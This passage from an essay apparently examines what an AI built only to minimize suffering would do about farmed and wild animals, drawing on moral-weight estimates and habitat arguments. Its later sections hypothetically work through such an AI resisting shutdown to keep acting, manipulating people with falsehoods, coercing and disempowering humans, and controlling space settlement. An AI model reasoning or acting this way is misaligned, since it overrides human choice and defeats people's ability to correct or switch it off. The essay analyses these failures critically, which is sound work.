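where *N* is the number of animals, *t* is how many hours each one suffers, *k* is the average intensity of that suffering as a share of the worst the animal can feel, and *w* is its moral weight.

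The hours in the table are an upper limit on *N* × *t*, because no animal suffers at every moment. How close the true value is to that limit depends on the animals' conditions. Green Queen reports an estimate that about 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms. For shrimps, Rethink Priorities' *Quantifying and prioritizing shrimp welfare threats* estimates how many animals each of 18 problems affects, how much it hurts and for how long. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare considerations for farmed shrimp* reports that some problems affect every farmed shrimp for most of its life, but warns that the huge number of shrimps doesn't prove that shrimp farming causes more suffering than other kinds of farming.

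The intensity of pain is harder to account for, because someone has to decide how much mild pain is as bad as a little severe pain. Anima International's example of a belief that designers might build into an AI is that one minute of excruciating pain could be as bad as 100 hours of annoying pain, a ratio of 6,000 to 1. The organisation considers the right ratio an open question.

Estimates of how much suffering food production causes depend heavily on how much worse excruciating pain is than annoying pain. The world slaughters about 9.5 meat chickens per person each year. If each chicken had one minute of excruciating pain at slaughter, the total would be as bad as 950 hours of annoying pain at a ratio of 6,000 to 1, but only 9.5 hours at 60 to 1.

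### How Rethink Priorities estimated moral weights

The leading attempt to compare species is Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, by Bob Fischer, who also doubted the figure for crop deaths. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel at one moment, on a scale where a human's range is 1. *Welfare Range Estimates* assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally in every species. Under these assumptions, an animal's welfare range can be used as its moral weight to compare an hour of its life with an hour of a human's.

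Nobody can measure how intense a chicken's pain is, so the researchers started from theories about what feelings are for. Pain might signal that something is bad for an animal, help it choose between options or help it learn. Each theory suggests traits that might go with stronger feelings. One is reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward. The researchers searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 100 such traits in 11 species and recorded most as present, absent or unknown.

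They then built several models that turn these traits into a welfare range. They dropped a few, such as one that critics might have accused of favouring animals and one with too many gaps in its data, and ran simulations on the rest. They also adjusted the results for how fast each species may experience time, which they estimated partly from how quickly a light must flicker before the animal sees it as steady. This adjustment raised some animals' scores, and in some models the new scores were higher than a human's.

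Finally, they multiplied by the probability that the species is sentient. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the technical document behind the estimates, gives an average probability of 0.925 for pigs and 0.876 for chickens.

The results include both adjustments:

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
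| Shrimps | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

A median of 0.332 compares how intense a chicken's and a person's feelings can be at a single moment. People live much longer, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person.

### Criticisms of the welfare ranges

Fischer calls the estimates placeholders and answers many objections, some of them about the scoring. One is that recording a trait as present or absent ignores how much of it an animal has. Another is that the search found few traits that species clearly lack, which probably makes the estimates too high. Fischer accepts this and thinks a cut of 25% to 50% might be reasonable, but not one of 90%. He also finds it implausible that bees scored higher than salmon, but he left the result alone because he saw no principled way to correct it.

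Other critics would change the assumptions. Some want to give neuron counts more weight, which would favour humans in most versions, although Fischer notes that some ways of using them would raise the estimates for invertebrates. He estimates that rejecting hedonism might cut the animal figures by about two thirds. The cut would not be larger because pleasure and pain also matter a great deal in most other theories of welfare.

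A deeper problem is that there is no independent way to test the estimates, as Fischer admits. If reversal learning had nothing to do with how intensely an animal feels pain, no experiment now available would show it. Fischer chose to include many traits because the estimates can't be tested, but adding traits doesn't help much if none of them varies with the intensity of pain.

The estimates also fit a suffering-minimizing objective imperfectly, because a welfare range covers both pleasure and pain, while the objective counts only pain. Suppose a human's range runs from −50 to 50 and a chicken's is a tenth as wide. If the chicken's range runs from −5 to 5, her worst pain is 10% as bad as a human's. If it runs from −9 to 1, her worst pain is 18% as bad, even though the range is the same width.

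An AI that minimizes expected suffering would also use the mean weight rather than the median. The published percentiles for shrimps show that at least 5% of the estimates are 1.149 or more and another 45% are at least 0.031, so the mean must be at least 0.07, more than twice the median of 0.031. A small chance that shrimps feel as much as humans can therefore greatly affect what the AI does.

### The break-even moral weight

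Suppose that a restriction, such as a ban on chicken meat, causes each person *C* hours of suffering a year and averts *H* hours of animal suffering for each person. For now, assume that these hours are equally intense, each relative to the worst that a human or a chicken can feel. The ban reduces total suffering if *wH* is greater than *C*. The moral weight at which it breaks even is therefore

$$w^{*}=\frac{C}{H}$$

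If a chicken's moral weight is above *w\**, the AI prefers the ban to leaving people alone. If the designer has given human suffering zero weight, *C* no longer counts, and any moral weight above zero for a chicken is enough. If an exemption counts only added human suffering, *C* still counts in full because the ban adds that suffering.

For chickens, *H* is at most 11,000 hours, the figure in the table of hours lived. A more cautious case assumes that chickens suffer for a tenth of their lives, which makes *H* 1,100 hours. No survey measures *C*, so it needs a wide range, from 5 to 365 hours a year. The low end is about six minutes a week of missing chicken. The high end is an hour every day, which seems very high even after averaging in the farmers and workers who would lose their livelihoods. The same range of *C* applies to shrimps, although most people would probably miss them less.

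| Case | *H* (hours) | Break-even weight if *C* = 5 | Break-even weight if *C* = 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens suffer all their lives | 11,000 | 0.0005 | 0.033 |
| Chickens suffer a tenth of their lives | 1,100 | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| Shrimps suffer all their lives | 252,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0014 |
| Shrimps suffer a tenth of their lives | 25,200 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |

At Rethink Priorities' median weight for chickens, the ban reduces suffering in both chicken cases at either value of *C*, though only barely in the least favourable case. Cutting the median by two thirds to account for critics of hedonism, and then by half to account for the missing negative results, leaves a weight of about 0.055. At that weight, the ban still reduces suffering at either value of *C* if chickens suffer all their lives. If they suffer for only a tenth of their lives, it does so only when *C* is below about 60 hours.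 At the 5th percentile weight, 0.002, the ban reduces suffering only if chickens suffer all their lives and people hardly mind the ban. If a human's capacity for welfare is 100,000 times a chicken's, the upper end of the estimate that Anima International reports, all 11,000 hours of chicken suffering are equivalent to less than seven minutes of human suffering.

The argument for a ban is stronger in rich countries that eat a lot of chicken. Canada slaughtered 785 million meat chickens in 2024, according to Animal Justice, or about 19 for each of its roughly 41 million people. That is twice the world average, so the break-even weights would be about half those in the table. Using the FAO's higher number of living chickens would also halve them.

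Shrimps have much lower break-even weights because there are so many of them, and their median weight of 0.031 is above all four break-even weights shown here. But their 5th percentile is zero, and at that weight no number of shrimps can justify any restriction. Fischer sees no good argument for putting the chance that adult shrimps are sentient below 1%. A sceptic who put it at 1%, and thought that a sentient shrimp would have a tenth of a human's range, would get a weight of 0.001. The ban on shrimp farming would then be worthwhile if *C* were 5 hours but not if it were 365.

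The result in both cases depends most on moral weight. The number of chickens is uncertain by a factor of about two, the assumed share of life spent suffering varies by a factor of ten, and *C* varies by a factor of 73. Rethink Priorities' range for a chicken's moral weight spans a factor of more than 400, and its range for a shrimp's starts at zero. Learning what a shrimp feels, if anything, could therefore reverse the AI's decision, while a more precise count of the animals would barely change it.

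Intensity could matter nearly as much. An hour of a person missing chicken is probably much milder than an hour of a chicken's pain. If it were a tenth as intense, all the break-even weights would fall to a tenth of their values. *H* also depends on what people eat instead. If they replaced chicken with farmed shrimp, a ban on chicken might well increase animal suffering.

### Farmed animals with good lives

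Some farmed animals may have lives worth living. Anima International lists this among the questions that divide animal ethicists, though its essay gives only a 10% chance that hens in battery cages have such lives. The experts whose scores Knutsson reported disagreed about whether meat chickens have good or very bad lives. If farmed animals' lives are good overall, someone who counts happiness as well as suffering has a reason to keep the farms.

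An AI that only minimizes suffering would rate it better that a cow who suffers for 100 hours had never been born, however many contented years she spends in a field. That is a serious objection to the objective, and a farmer who resisted the AI on these grounds might well be right, but the objection wouldn't change what the AI does.

However, better farms would change this by reducing *H*. If chickens suffered for only a hundredth of their lives, *H* would be 110 hours and the break-even weight would be between 0.05 and 3.3. At the upper end, the ban would do more harm than good even if a chicken counted as much as a human. Improving conditions on farms would therefore protect both the animals and people's freedom to farm.

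### Whether one person's choice affects production

A different objection is that one shopper can't change how many chickens farmers raise. A supermarket orders thousands of birds at a time and won't order fewer because one customer bought beans instead. If so, stopping her from buying chicken would make her worse off and spare no animal.

The usual answer relies on the expected effect. Suppose a supplier raises 1,000 fewer birds each time sales fall by 1,000. A shopper who buys one fewer chicken, without knowing how close sales are to that point, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the cut, so her expected effect is about one bird. More generally, if 1,000 people each giving up one chicken would reduce production by 1,000, their average effect must be one chicken each. Rethink Priorities also assumes that changes in diet lower production, since it describes them as preventing animals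 from coming into existence.

However, some shoppers may have reason to think they are nowhere near a threshold, for example because a shop always throws away unsold chicken. Lower demand also lowers the price, so other people buy more. Both effects would reduce *H* for an AI that steered one person at a time. A worldwide ban on eating chicken would avoid the problem, because nobody else could legally buy the birds. Under a ban in only one country, farmers there could still export. If buyers abroad took 40% of the chickens, *H* would fall by 40% and the break-even weight would rise by two thirds.

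## Habitat change and the disputed direction of humanity's effect

Counts of animals killed for food leave out most of the animals that people affect. Fields, roads and towns also change how many wild animals are born. If they prevent enough births, humans might reduce total animal suffering, even with the suffering on farms included. A suffering-minimizing AI might then have reason to favor more human activity.

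### Clearing land and the number of animals born

In *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2016) accepts that burning a rainforest or building over a swamp causes severe suffering at first, but argues that the births prevented over the following decades matter more.

Let *K* be the suffering that clearing a hectare adds at once, beyond what the same animals would have suffered in dying some other way. Afterwards, *b* fewer animals are born there each year, and each of them would have suffered *s* on average. Clearing lowers total suffering if the land stays clear for longer than

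$$T^{*}=\frac{K}{b\,s}$$

years. With invented numbers, if clearing adds 3,000 units of suffering and prevents 500 births a year, at 2 units each, it breaks even after three years. If the forest grows back after two, clearing did more harm than good.

Births can be very numerous because most small animals have far more young than can survive. If a pair of fish in a stable population lays 1,000 eggs, on average two of the offspring live to breed and the other 998 die early. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* argues that small animals such as minnows and insects experience almost all the happiness and suffering in nature. The adults live for a few years at most, and nearly all the young die within days or weeks, possibly in pain.

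The number of animals a place can feed depends largely on how much its plants grow. Washington State University's *Follow the Energy* gives this as the reason a rainforest holds so many more creatures than a desert. Tomasik later wished he had put "plant growth" in his title instead of "habitat", because people sometimes destroy a habitat while increasing its plant growth, as when they irrigate a desert for cattle.

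### Whether wild animals' lives are bad on the whole

Tomasik favours habitat loss partly because he believes that most small wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued for this in 1995, based on how many young die and on a mathematical proof about evolution. In 2019 he and Zach Groff corrected an error in the proof, and the corrected model doesn't show whether suffering or enjoyment predominates. *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer*, Groff's summary of the correction, warns that many later works rely on the 1995 paper, often through several sources that all cite it.

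The correction also suggested some hope that animals almost certain to die young feel less severe pain. If feeling pain uses up an animal's resources and does little to help it survive, natural selection should have made that pain milder. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026) finds this plausible for adult mayflies, which need their limbs for only the day or two they live. The argument doesn't work for sea turtles. Most hatchlings die, but only survivors pass on their genes, and they need their limbs for 50 years or more, so hatchlings probably feel pain in full. Frequent hunger wouldn't become milder either, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food.

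The disagreement is still wide. *Most Animals Have Bad Lives* concludes that people should support reducing wild populations, while *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering* rejects Tomasik's argument altogether. One commenter on *Most Animals Have Bad Lives* points out that animals with huge broods may have minds very alien to ours. When so few offspring survive, a single meal or mating could be worth a high risk of losing a limb, and the animal's pleasures and pains may have evolved to match. Even the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Five Questions About Wild Animal Suffering* says that researchers lack basic knowledge about the quality of wild lives. Given this evidence, nobody who counts happiness as well as suffering should be confident that fewer wild animals would be better.

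An AI that only minimizes suffering can ignore most of this dispute, because it gives no weight to enjoyment. It would still need to know how much a newly hatched larva can feel, and whether clearing land makes life worse for the animals that remain. Clearing may make their lives worse, since animals tend to fare worse in conditions unlike those they evolved in, but survivors may gain from having fewer competitors. Luke Hecht of the Wild Animal Initiative argues that fairly small reductions in population density could sometimes improve animals' lives a great deal.

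### Tomasik's estimate of humanity's net effect

Several surveys suggest that wildlife has declined steeply. A worldwide index of vertebrate populations roughly halved over 40 years, and an index of invertebrates fell by 45%. In *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering* (2016), Tomasik doubts that the number of animals fell nearly as much. Such indices average the percentage changes in different populations without weighting them by size. If elephants decline by 80% and mice not at all, the average decline is 40%, but mice are so numerous that the total number of animals hardly changes. Insect surveys are also limited by where they sample. Traps in one German nature reserve caught 78% less insect mass in 2013 than in 1989, but they mainly catch insects that fly about a metre above the ground, so their catch is weak evidence about mites and springtails in the soil.

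Tomasik therefore assumes that humans have reduced insect numbers by only 10%. With about 10<sup>18</sup> insects on Earth and 7 billion people, this gives

$$\frac{0.1\times10^{18}}{7\times10^{9}}\approx1.4\times10^{7}$$

so each person prevents about 14 million insect-years a year, where an insect-year is one insect alive for one year. As a check, he considers forests, which have shrunk from about 46% of the world's land to 31%. If forest holds 1.5 times as many insects per hectare as other land, this loss alone would have cut insect numbers by 6%.

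He then compares the wild animals that humans prevent from existing with the animals they farm. The table shows how many wild animals would together suffer as much as the farmed animals.

| Comparison | Farmed animals, as equivalent wild animals | Wild animals prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals and birds, counted equally | 48 billion | 50 billion |
| Livestock and insects, weighted by neurons | 3.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |
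| Cattle and insects, weighted by body mass | 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |

In the first row, a farmed animal counts as suffering twice as much as a wild one, and in the second, five times as much before any adjustment for neurons. If only mammals and birds are counted, the two effects cancel out. Weighting by neurons makes the reduction in insects about 30 times as important as livestock farming. Weighting by body mass makes cattle alone nearly as important as all the insects, and including other livestock could make livestock more important.

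Rethink Priorities' estimates would give insects far more weight than neuron counts do. Its median weight for a chicken is only about 11 times its median for a shrimp. If insects had the same weight as shrimps, the insects that humans prevent from existing would outweigh all farmed poultry by tens of thousands to one, even if poultry suffered five times as intensely. People who give small animals substantial weight therefore have the strongest reason to think that humanity's net effect depends on wild animals.

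The estimate also depends on a guess about how humans have changed insect numbers. If humans had instead raised them by 1%, they would have added 10<sup>16</sup> insects, about three times the livestock total in the neuron comparison. Tomasik takes this possibility seriously. He distrusts the wildlife indices mainly because plant growth has fallen much less than they have, with one study putting the loss from changes in land cover at about 5%. He also cites an analysis that leaves it unclear whether humans have reduced animal populations at all when each animal is weighted by its sentience. He last made a substantial update in 2018, and the estimate is best read as an illustration of how the calculation works.

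### Land uses that raise or lower small-animal numbers

The direction of the effect on animal suffering is easier to judge for some land uses than for humanity as a whole. The table draws on Tomasik's essays and three related pieces: *Crop Cultivation and Wild Animals*, *Lower Crop Yields Reduce Invertebrate Suffering Given Certain Assumptions* and *How Cattle Grazing Affects Insect Populations*.

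| Land use | Likely effect on small animals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low-yield crops on former forest or prairie | Fewer | Less plant growth |
| Irrigated crops in a desert | More | More plant growth |
| Fertilizer that runs into clear lakes | More | More algae and other food |
| Cattle grazing on natural grassland | Probably fewer | Cattle eat plants that would feed smaller animals |
| Fishing for large species | Sometimes more | Fewer predators eat the smaller ones |
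| Burning fossil fuels | Unclear | Deserts may spread in some places and turn green in others |

Crops cover about 11% of the world's land, and their effect on animals depends on the animals' size. *Crop Cultivation and Wild Animals* reports an estimate that each extra hectare prevents 30 mammal and bird life-years a year. Another estimate, a very crude one, is that farming a hectare kills about 15 mice. The evidence conflicts for smaller creatures. A gram of farm soil usually holds fewer than 100 nematodes (tiny worms), while forest soil holds several hundred. But farming has raised plant growth across the American Great Plains by about 10%, and crops are often easier for insects to digest than wood or grass.

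Even a small effect in either direction would involve huge numbers of animals. The average American's food takes about half a hectare of cropland. If a hectare holds 10 million insects and farming changes that by 5%, each American creates or prevents roughly 300,000 insect-years a year. Researchers who counted arthropods (insects, mites and their relatives) in ordinary pasture found about 264,000 per square metre, or 2.6 billion per hectare. At that density, the same 5% change would amount to tens of millions of arthropod-years a year per American.

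### Buhler's case for suspending judgement

Jim Buhler argued in 2026 that nobody has good grounds for a verdict on totals like these. He was criticizing the assumption that keeping humans safe from AI is also good for animals. Animal farming would not exist without humans in charge, so protecting humans adds to suffering on farms. Protecting humans would be good for animals overall only if it also helped wild animals enough to outweigh that suffering.

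Buhler doubts that anyone can presume that protecting humans is good for animals. People might one day help wild animals deliberately, but they may never care enough, and their efforts could backfire. They might also continue to reduce wild populations by accident, but past declines are a poor guide to a future transformed by technology. One supporter of this second view gives it a 65% chance of being right. Buhler sees no better reason for 65% than for 37%, which would reverse the conclusion. He argues only that the case for a benefit to animals fails, and doesn't claim that protecting humans is bad for them.

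Having no idea of the total is different from expecting it to be zero. Buhler imagines a friend who buys and resells goods. The friend offers you either $1 or $20 plus a share of her profit or loss, which could be anything from a $1,000 loss to a $1,000 gain. Someone who treats the unknown share as worth zero on average will take the $20 offer, but Buhler isn't sure that this is right.

In *Compassionate Purpose*, Vinding responds to similar arguments by distinguishing enormous uncertainty from complete cluelessness, which is a much stronger and more controversial claim. This reply is reasonable for particular practices, such as paving a fertile meadow, which almost certainly reduces the number of insects there. But Buhler's position is hard to dismiss for humanity as a whole, because a change of a few percentage points in insect numbers can reverse the direction of the total effect.

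An AI that minimizes expected suffering could not suspend judgement, because it needs a probability for each outcome. It would act on an estimate of 65% or 37% however arbitrary the number was. Its designer could instead give it a range of probabilities and let it choose any plan unless another does better at every probability in the range. Both leaving humans alone and taking control of them might then be permissible. To protect people, the designer would have to add a rule that the AI leaves them alone when neither plan is clearly better.

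### Three cases for the AI

Whether humans add to animal suffering or reduce it, the AI can reduce it more by intervening than by leaving them alone. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Farms cause 100 units of animal suffering a year, and other land use either prevents or adds wild-animal suffering. A score of zero is the amount of animal suffering there would be if people neither farmed animals nor changed the land, and lower scores mean less suffering.

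| Effect of land use on wild animals | Leave humans alone | Stop farming animals and changing land | Stop farming animals but keep changing land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents 60 | 40 | 0 | −60 |
| Prevents 150 | −50 | 0 | −150 |
| Adds 60 | 160 | 0 | 60 |

In the first and third rows, humans add suffering on balance, so even a crude limit on all human activity would help. A limit that distinguished between practices might help more. In the first row, if people abandoned their farms, forest and grass would return and feed more wild animals. The AI's objective would therefore favor closing the farms and keeping the land bare.

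In the second row, humans reduce suffering by 50 units on balance. The AI's objective would therefore favor keeping them, but it would still favor closing the farms, which would prevent another 100 units of suffering, and directing how people use land. The Breakthrough Institute describes a debate over whether to farm intensively on a small area, which spares natural habitat, or less intensively on a larger one, which leaves more room for wildlife on the farm. Both strategies aim to protect wildlife, but the AI's objective would favor having less of it. The AI would therefore have reason to obstruct a different group of people, those who plant forests, restore wetlands or campaign for national parks.

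Some practices cause suffering and reduce it in ways that are hard to separate. On Tomasik's neuron weighting, and with his generous allowance for how much livestock suffer, a year of a cow's life is as bad as 500,000 insect-years. If the cow grazes one hectare that would otherwise hold 10 million insects, and reduces their number by more than 5%, ranching her lowers total suffering. An AI with those weights might keep the ranch open, at least until it had a machine that could remove the grass and couldn't suffer.

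Human activity in general is useful to the AI only while it reduces wild-animal numbers more efficiently than the AI's own machines could. After that, people are no longer needed for this purpose, but their farms still cause suffering. Ng opposed destroying nature because he hoped that people would eventually learn to help wild animals. Tomasik doubted that anyone could greatly improve the lives of insects and small sea creatures without "god-like technology", which a very capable AI might have. But an AI that only minimizes suffering would prefer to end wild-animal life painlessly rather than care for the animals over a long period, unless losing them increased human suffering, for instance because crops went unpollinated.

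People who believe that suffering predominates in nature still have reasons to be cautious about acting on that belief. *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* lists irreversibility, unpredictable knock-on effects, and norms against fanaticism and acting alone. An AI that minimizes suffering would consider the first two because they could increase total suffering. It would follow the norms only where breaking them would cause more suffering than it prevented.

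If the AI doesn't know whether human changes to habitat increase or reduce animal suffering, it has a reason to find out. Suppose a limit on land use is equally likely to prevent 100 units of suffering or to add 100. Imposing it without further research prevents no suffering on average. If the AI does the research first and imposes the limit only if it helps, it prevents 50 units on average. That gain depends on the AI being able to act later. If there is a 20% chance that people will switch it off before it finishes, the expected gain falls to 40 units, so preventing the shutdown is worth up to 10 units.

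This gives the AI only a limited reason to keep control. It needs to protect its ability to act later, which doesn't require it to govern what people eat or build. If protecting that ability would add more than 10 units of human suffering, and the AI counts them, it should accept the risk of losing it. Research may also fail to settle the question. If it has only a 10% chance of success, preventing a shutdown justifies adding at most 1 unit of suffering, and if it has no chance, preventing a shutdown justifies adding none. Buhler makes a related objection to people who want humanity to survive so that later generations can correct its mistakes. Keeping options open reduces suffering only if there is reason to think that someone will use them well. The AI at least knows its own goal, but it would still need evidence that it could learn the answer.

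So some conflict with human agency remains in all three cases, as long as human choices affect the total and the AI can change them without adding more suffering than it prevents. In the first two rows of the table, leaving people alone is 100 units worse than the best plan because the farms cause 100 units of suffering. The conflict over farms would disappear if control added more than 100 units of human suffering, or if people gave up the farms themselves. Ending the conflict over land would also require people to use land in the way that minimizes suffering, which is less likely because many people love forests.

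### Wildlife beyond Earth

People could also take wildlife to other planets. A single planet with as many insects as Earth would add 10<sup>18</sup> of them, ten times the number that Tomasik estimates humans prevent from existing on Earth. Settlers might create ecosystems to maintain breathable air, to supply food or because they love nature.

The main reason to doubt that people would spread ecosystems through space on a large scale is that resources are limited even there. Land and energy spent on a forest full of animals are not available for homes, machines or other things people want, and on Earth people have usually given up nature when it conflicted with those uses. Future settlers could also grow food far more efficiently without animals. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* holds that spreading ecosystems would never be a top priority, even for people who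 think wild animals are happy on the whole, because there are better ways to make the most of the future.

This is a good reason to expect wildlife to take up only a small share of space, but a small share could still be enormous. If people settled a million planets and left one in a thousand to nature, there would be a thousand living worlds. Someone who counts happiness might accept that if enough people flourished on the other 999,000, but an AI that only minimized suffering would not. It would also count any suffering among the settlers and among artificial minds, which Tomasik expects to be the larger problem. He thinks a larger human population could hasten space settlement, and that this might outweigh all the wild-animal suffering the larger population prevented on Earth.

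The AI would therefore have a strong reason to control what leaves Earth, even if it thought people were unlikely to spread wildlife, because a 1% chance of a thousand living worlds is equivalent, on average, to ten more Earths. Stopping settlers from taking animals might be enough, and would leave the settlers free in most other respects. But if they took plants and microbes, animals might eventually evolve, so an AI that cares about the distant future as much as the present would have reason to stop settlers from taking those too.

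## Restriction, coercion and disempowerment short of extinction

A rule against killing humans would still let the AI impose much harsher measures on Earth than checking what settlers carry to other planets. The table lists seven measures, roughly in order of how much choice they take from people.

| Measure | Suffering it would avert | Choice it removes | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
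| Substitution: supplying something people accept in place of a harmful practice | Farming and fishing for everyone who switches | None | People who prefer the original; animals in laboratories and in the wild |
| Persuasion: giving people reasons they can examine and reject | Whatever people agree to give up | None | People who disagree or change their minds |
| Manipulation: changing what people do by getting around their judgement | The same, with fewer people holding out | The choice they would have made with accurate information | Anyone who finds out |
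| Prohibition: a law that people pass and can repeal | Most of the practice, wherever the law applies | The practice itself | Illegal farms, other countries, repeal |
| Coercion: force or threats from the AI, whatever the law says | Illegal farms and countries that refuse a ban | Refusing | Anger, hidden farms and attempts to fight back |
| Limits on land or population | Suffering that depends on habitat or on the number of people | Where to build, what to plant, whether to have children | The chance that people later undo the limits |
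| Disempowerment: lasting loss of humans' ability to decide how their societies and future go | The suffering that a reversal would cause | Changing course | Human suffering, and animals the AI cannot reach |

The line between restriction and coercion is not sharp, because police and courts use force to uphold a ban. But voters who pass a ban can repeal it, while people whom an AI threatens have no such remedy. Persuasion can also become manipulation, for example when the AI falsely tells a man that eggs will give him cancer.

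An AI whose only objective is to minimize suffering would choose gentler measures only where they leave less suffering in total. If the objective counts human suffering, gentler measures would often do so.

### Cheap substitutes

Nobody would need to ban farmed meat if something tastier and cheaper replaced it. The most discussed candidate is cultivated meat, which companies make by taking cells from an animal and growing them in a nutrient liquid, called a medium, inside steel tanks called bioreactors.

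There are good reasons to expect an advanced AI to make progress on cultivated meat. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* notes that the relevant cells often divide every 20 to 70 hours, so automated laboratories could run many experiments quickly, and that several lines of research could proceed in parallel. A reader commenting on *Cultivating hope* estimates that cultivated chicken might eventually cost about a third as much as ordinary chicken if the cells wasted almost no protein. A chicken eats about 0.4 kg of protein per kilogram of body weight, and about 0.13 kg of that ends up in the meat.

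Prices today are nowhere near that. *AI and Cultivated Meat* (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026) cites a 2021 estimate of $37 per kilogram, which assumes that the industry produces 100 million kilograms a year. Companies have since claimed much lower costs. One says that its growth medium costs 7 cents a litre, but outsiders can't easily verify such figures, and they would also need to know how many litres a kilogram of meat requires to work out its cost. Believer Meats obtained US approval and built a plant able to produce 12 million kilograms a year, then filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Retail prices are rare, but *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves* (Opeyemi) reports that a California shop charged $13.99 for eight meatballs made of plant protein and cultivated pork fat, which it sold for a single day.

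Cultivated meat is also hard to produce at scale. At current productivity, producing just 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the bioreactor capacity of the whole pharmaceutical industry. Investment in cultivated meat companies fell from about $1 billion in 2021 to $74 million in 2025, according to Moulange and McAuliffe. The surviving companies report progress. Food Ingredients First's *A very good time to invest* (2026) describes a French company, Parima, that can now grow duck cells by the tonne and has permission to sell them in Singapore.

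In many places the law is moving the other way. Eight American states, with about 75 million people, ban the sale of cultivated meat, as do Italy and Hungary. Some of the American bans are temporary, such as South Dakota's, which runs until June 2031. Ojo's *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat* reports that violating South Dakota's ban can lead to 30 days in jail. The European Union's food safety agency may give its first opinion on a cultivated product in early 2027, but four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population could still block approval. Florida's governor described his state's ban as resistance to a plan by the "global elite" to force people to eat meat from a petri dish. So some people already regard the mere offer of a substitute as coercion, and learning that a powerful AI was behind it would be unlikely to reassure them.

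Nobody yet knows how many consumers would switch to cultivated meat. Among Americans who said in 2024 that they were unlikely to try it, 37% preferred conventional meat and 36% thought cultivated meat wasn't natural. Surveys may overstate people's willingness to change. In one experiment, 59% of the meals people chose hypothetically were meat-free, compared with 36% in real sales. A more encouraging study gave people two ordinary burgers and told them one was cultivated. They rated that one as tastier, though this may be because the researchers served it in smaller pieces.

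Moulange and McAuliffe, who assume that nobody builds human-level AI in the next five years, expect AI to help in that time with cells, media and scaling up, but see little sign that it will help with bans or public distrust. Lewis Bollard's *What could AI mean for animals?*, the Open Philanthropy essay on factory farming cited earlier, looks further ahead. Bollard is "a bit more optimistic in the longer run", but pessimistic about the near term because meat producers quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanized slaughter while largely avoiding technologies that would spare animals pain. For every use of AI that improves animals' lives, he sees many more that raise output, such as a Microsoft system that helped a shrimp farm produce 50% more per acre. The essay suggests that AI better than humans at every cognitive task may be only decades away, an estimate that now looks dated, so its "near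 term" covers less time than it did.

### Barriers that depend on human choices

Hannah McKay's *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* (2026) lists what has to happen before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most fields, could replace farming in this way. Somebody has to prioritize cultivated meat, the remaining science has to work, and factories have to produce the meat cheaply. Regulators have to speed up, politicians have to lift bans, and consumers have to want the product. All of this has to happen soon enough to help animals.

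McKay shows how the odds multiply by assigning example probabilities to five of these conditions: 95% for the science, 85% for manufacturing, 50% for regulators, 40% for politics and 70% for consumers. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 11%. McKay says these are not predictions. One commenter objects to the multiplication because governments can impose and lift bans until something stable emerges, so a single failure needn't be final. Another notes that plants and fungi could also replace meat.

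In the example, the two technical conditions have a combined probability of 81%, while the three that depend on regulators, politicians and shoppers have a combined probability of 14%. An AI that minimizes suffering would prioritize the project without being asked and, if capable enough, could probably solve the technical problems. The remaining barriers would mainly be human decisions. Another commenter argues that superintelligence would make regulators and political opposition irrelevant, and McKay accepts that most of the essay's conclusions fail if superintelligence follows AGI quickly. But an AI that made regulators and voters irrelevant would have won a conflict with human agency rather than avoided one.

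Success in every market might still not end farming. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* argues that the technology that makes cultivated meat cheap would make ordinary meat cheap too. Someone rich enough wouldn't care whether a year's supply cost $10 or $10.25, so people would buy whichever meat they liked more. The essay gives cultivated meat an 80% chance of being feasible and, if it is, a 40% chance that it or another method without living animals supplies most meat, for a combined chance of 32%. The blogger it responds to put the second figure at 70%, for a combined chance of 56%. Both estimates are guesses, but the point about wealth is persuasive.

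According to the same essay, wealth could also help, because farmers treat animals badly mainly to save money. A rich society could easily afford gentler farms, which would weaken the AI's reason to interfere.

If substitutes replaced 95% of the world's chicken-eating, people would still slaughter about 3.8 billion meat chickens a year. Banning the rest would spare a twentieth as many animals as a ban today and burden a twentieth as many people. The moral weight chickens would need for the ban to break even would therefore stay the same, unless the remaining customers minded more than average. They probably would, since they had refused every alternative. If they minded ten times as much, the break-even weight would be ten times as high. Substitution would shrink the conflict, because fewer people would be involved and a ban would be harder to justify when it fell on those it hurt most. But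 it might not end the conflict.

### Persuasion and manipulation

An AI could try to win over the people who remain by talking to them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive current systems are. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes.

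The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat, and AI moved them another 4.6 points. Professional fundraisers did worse than the debaters. AI still led by 4.1 points after debaters practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place.

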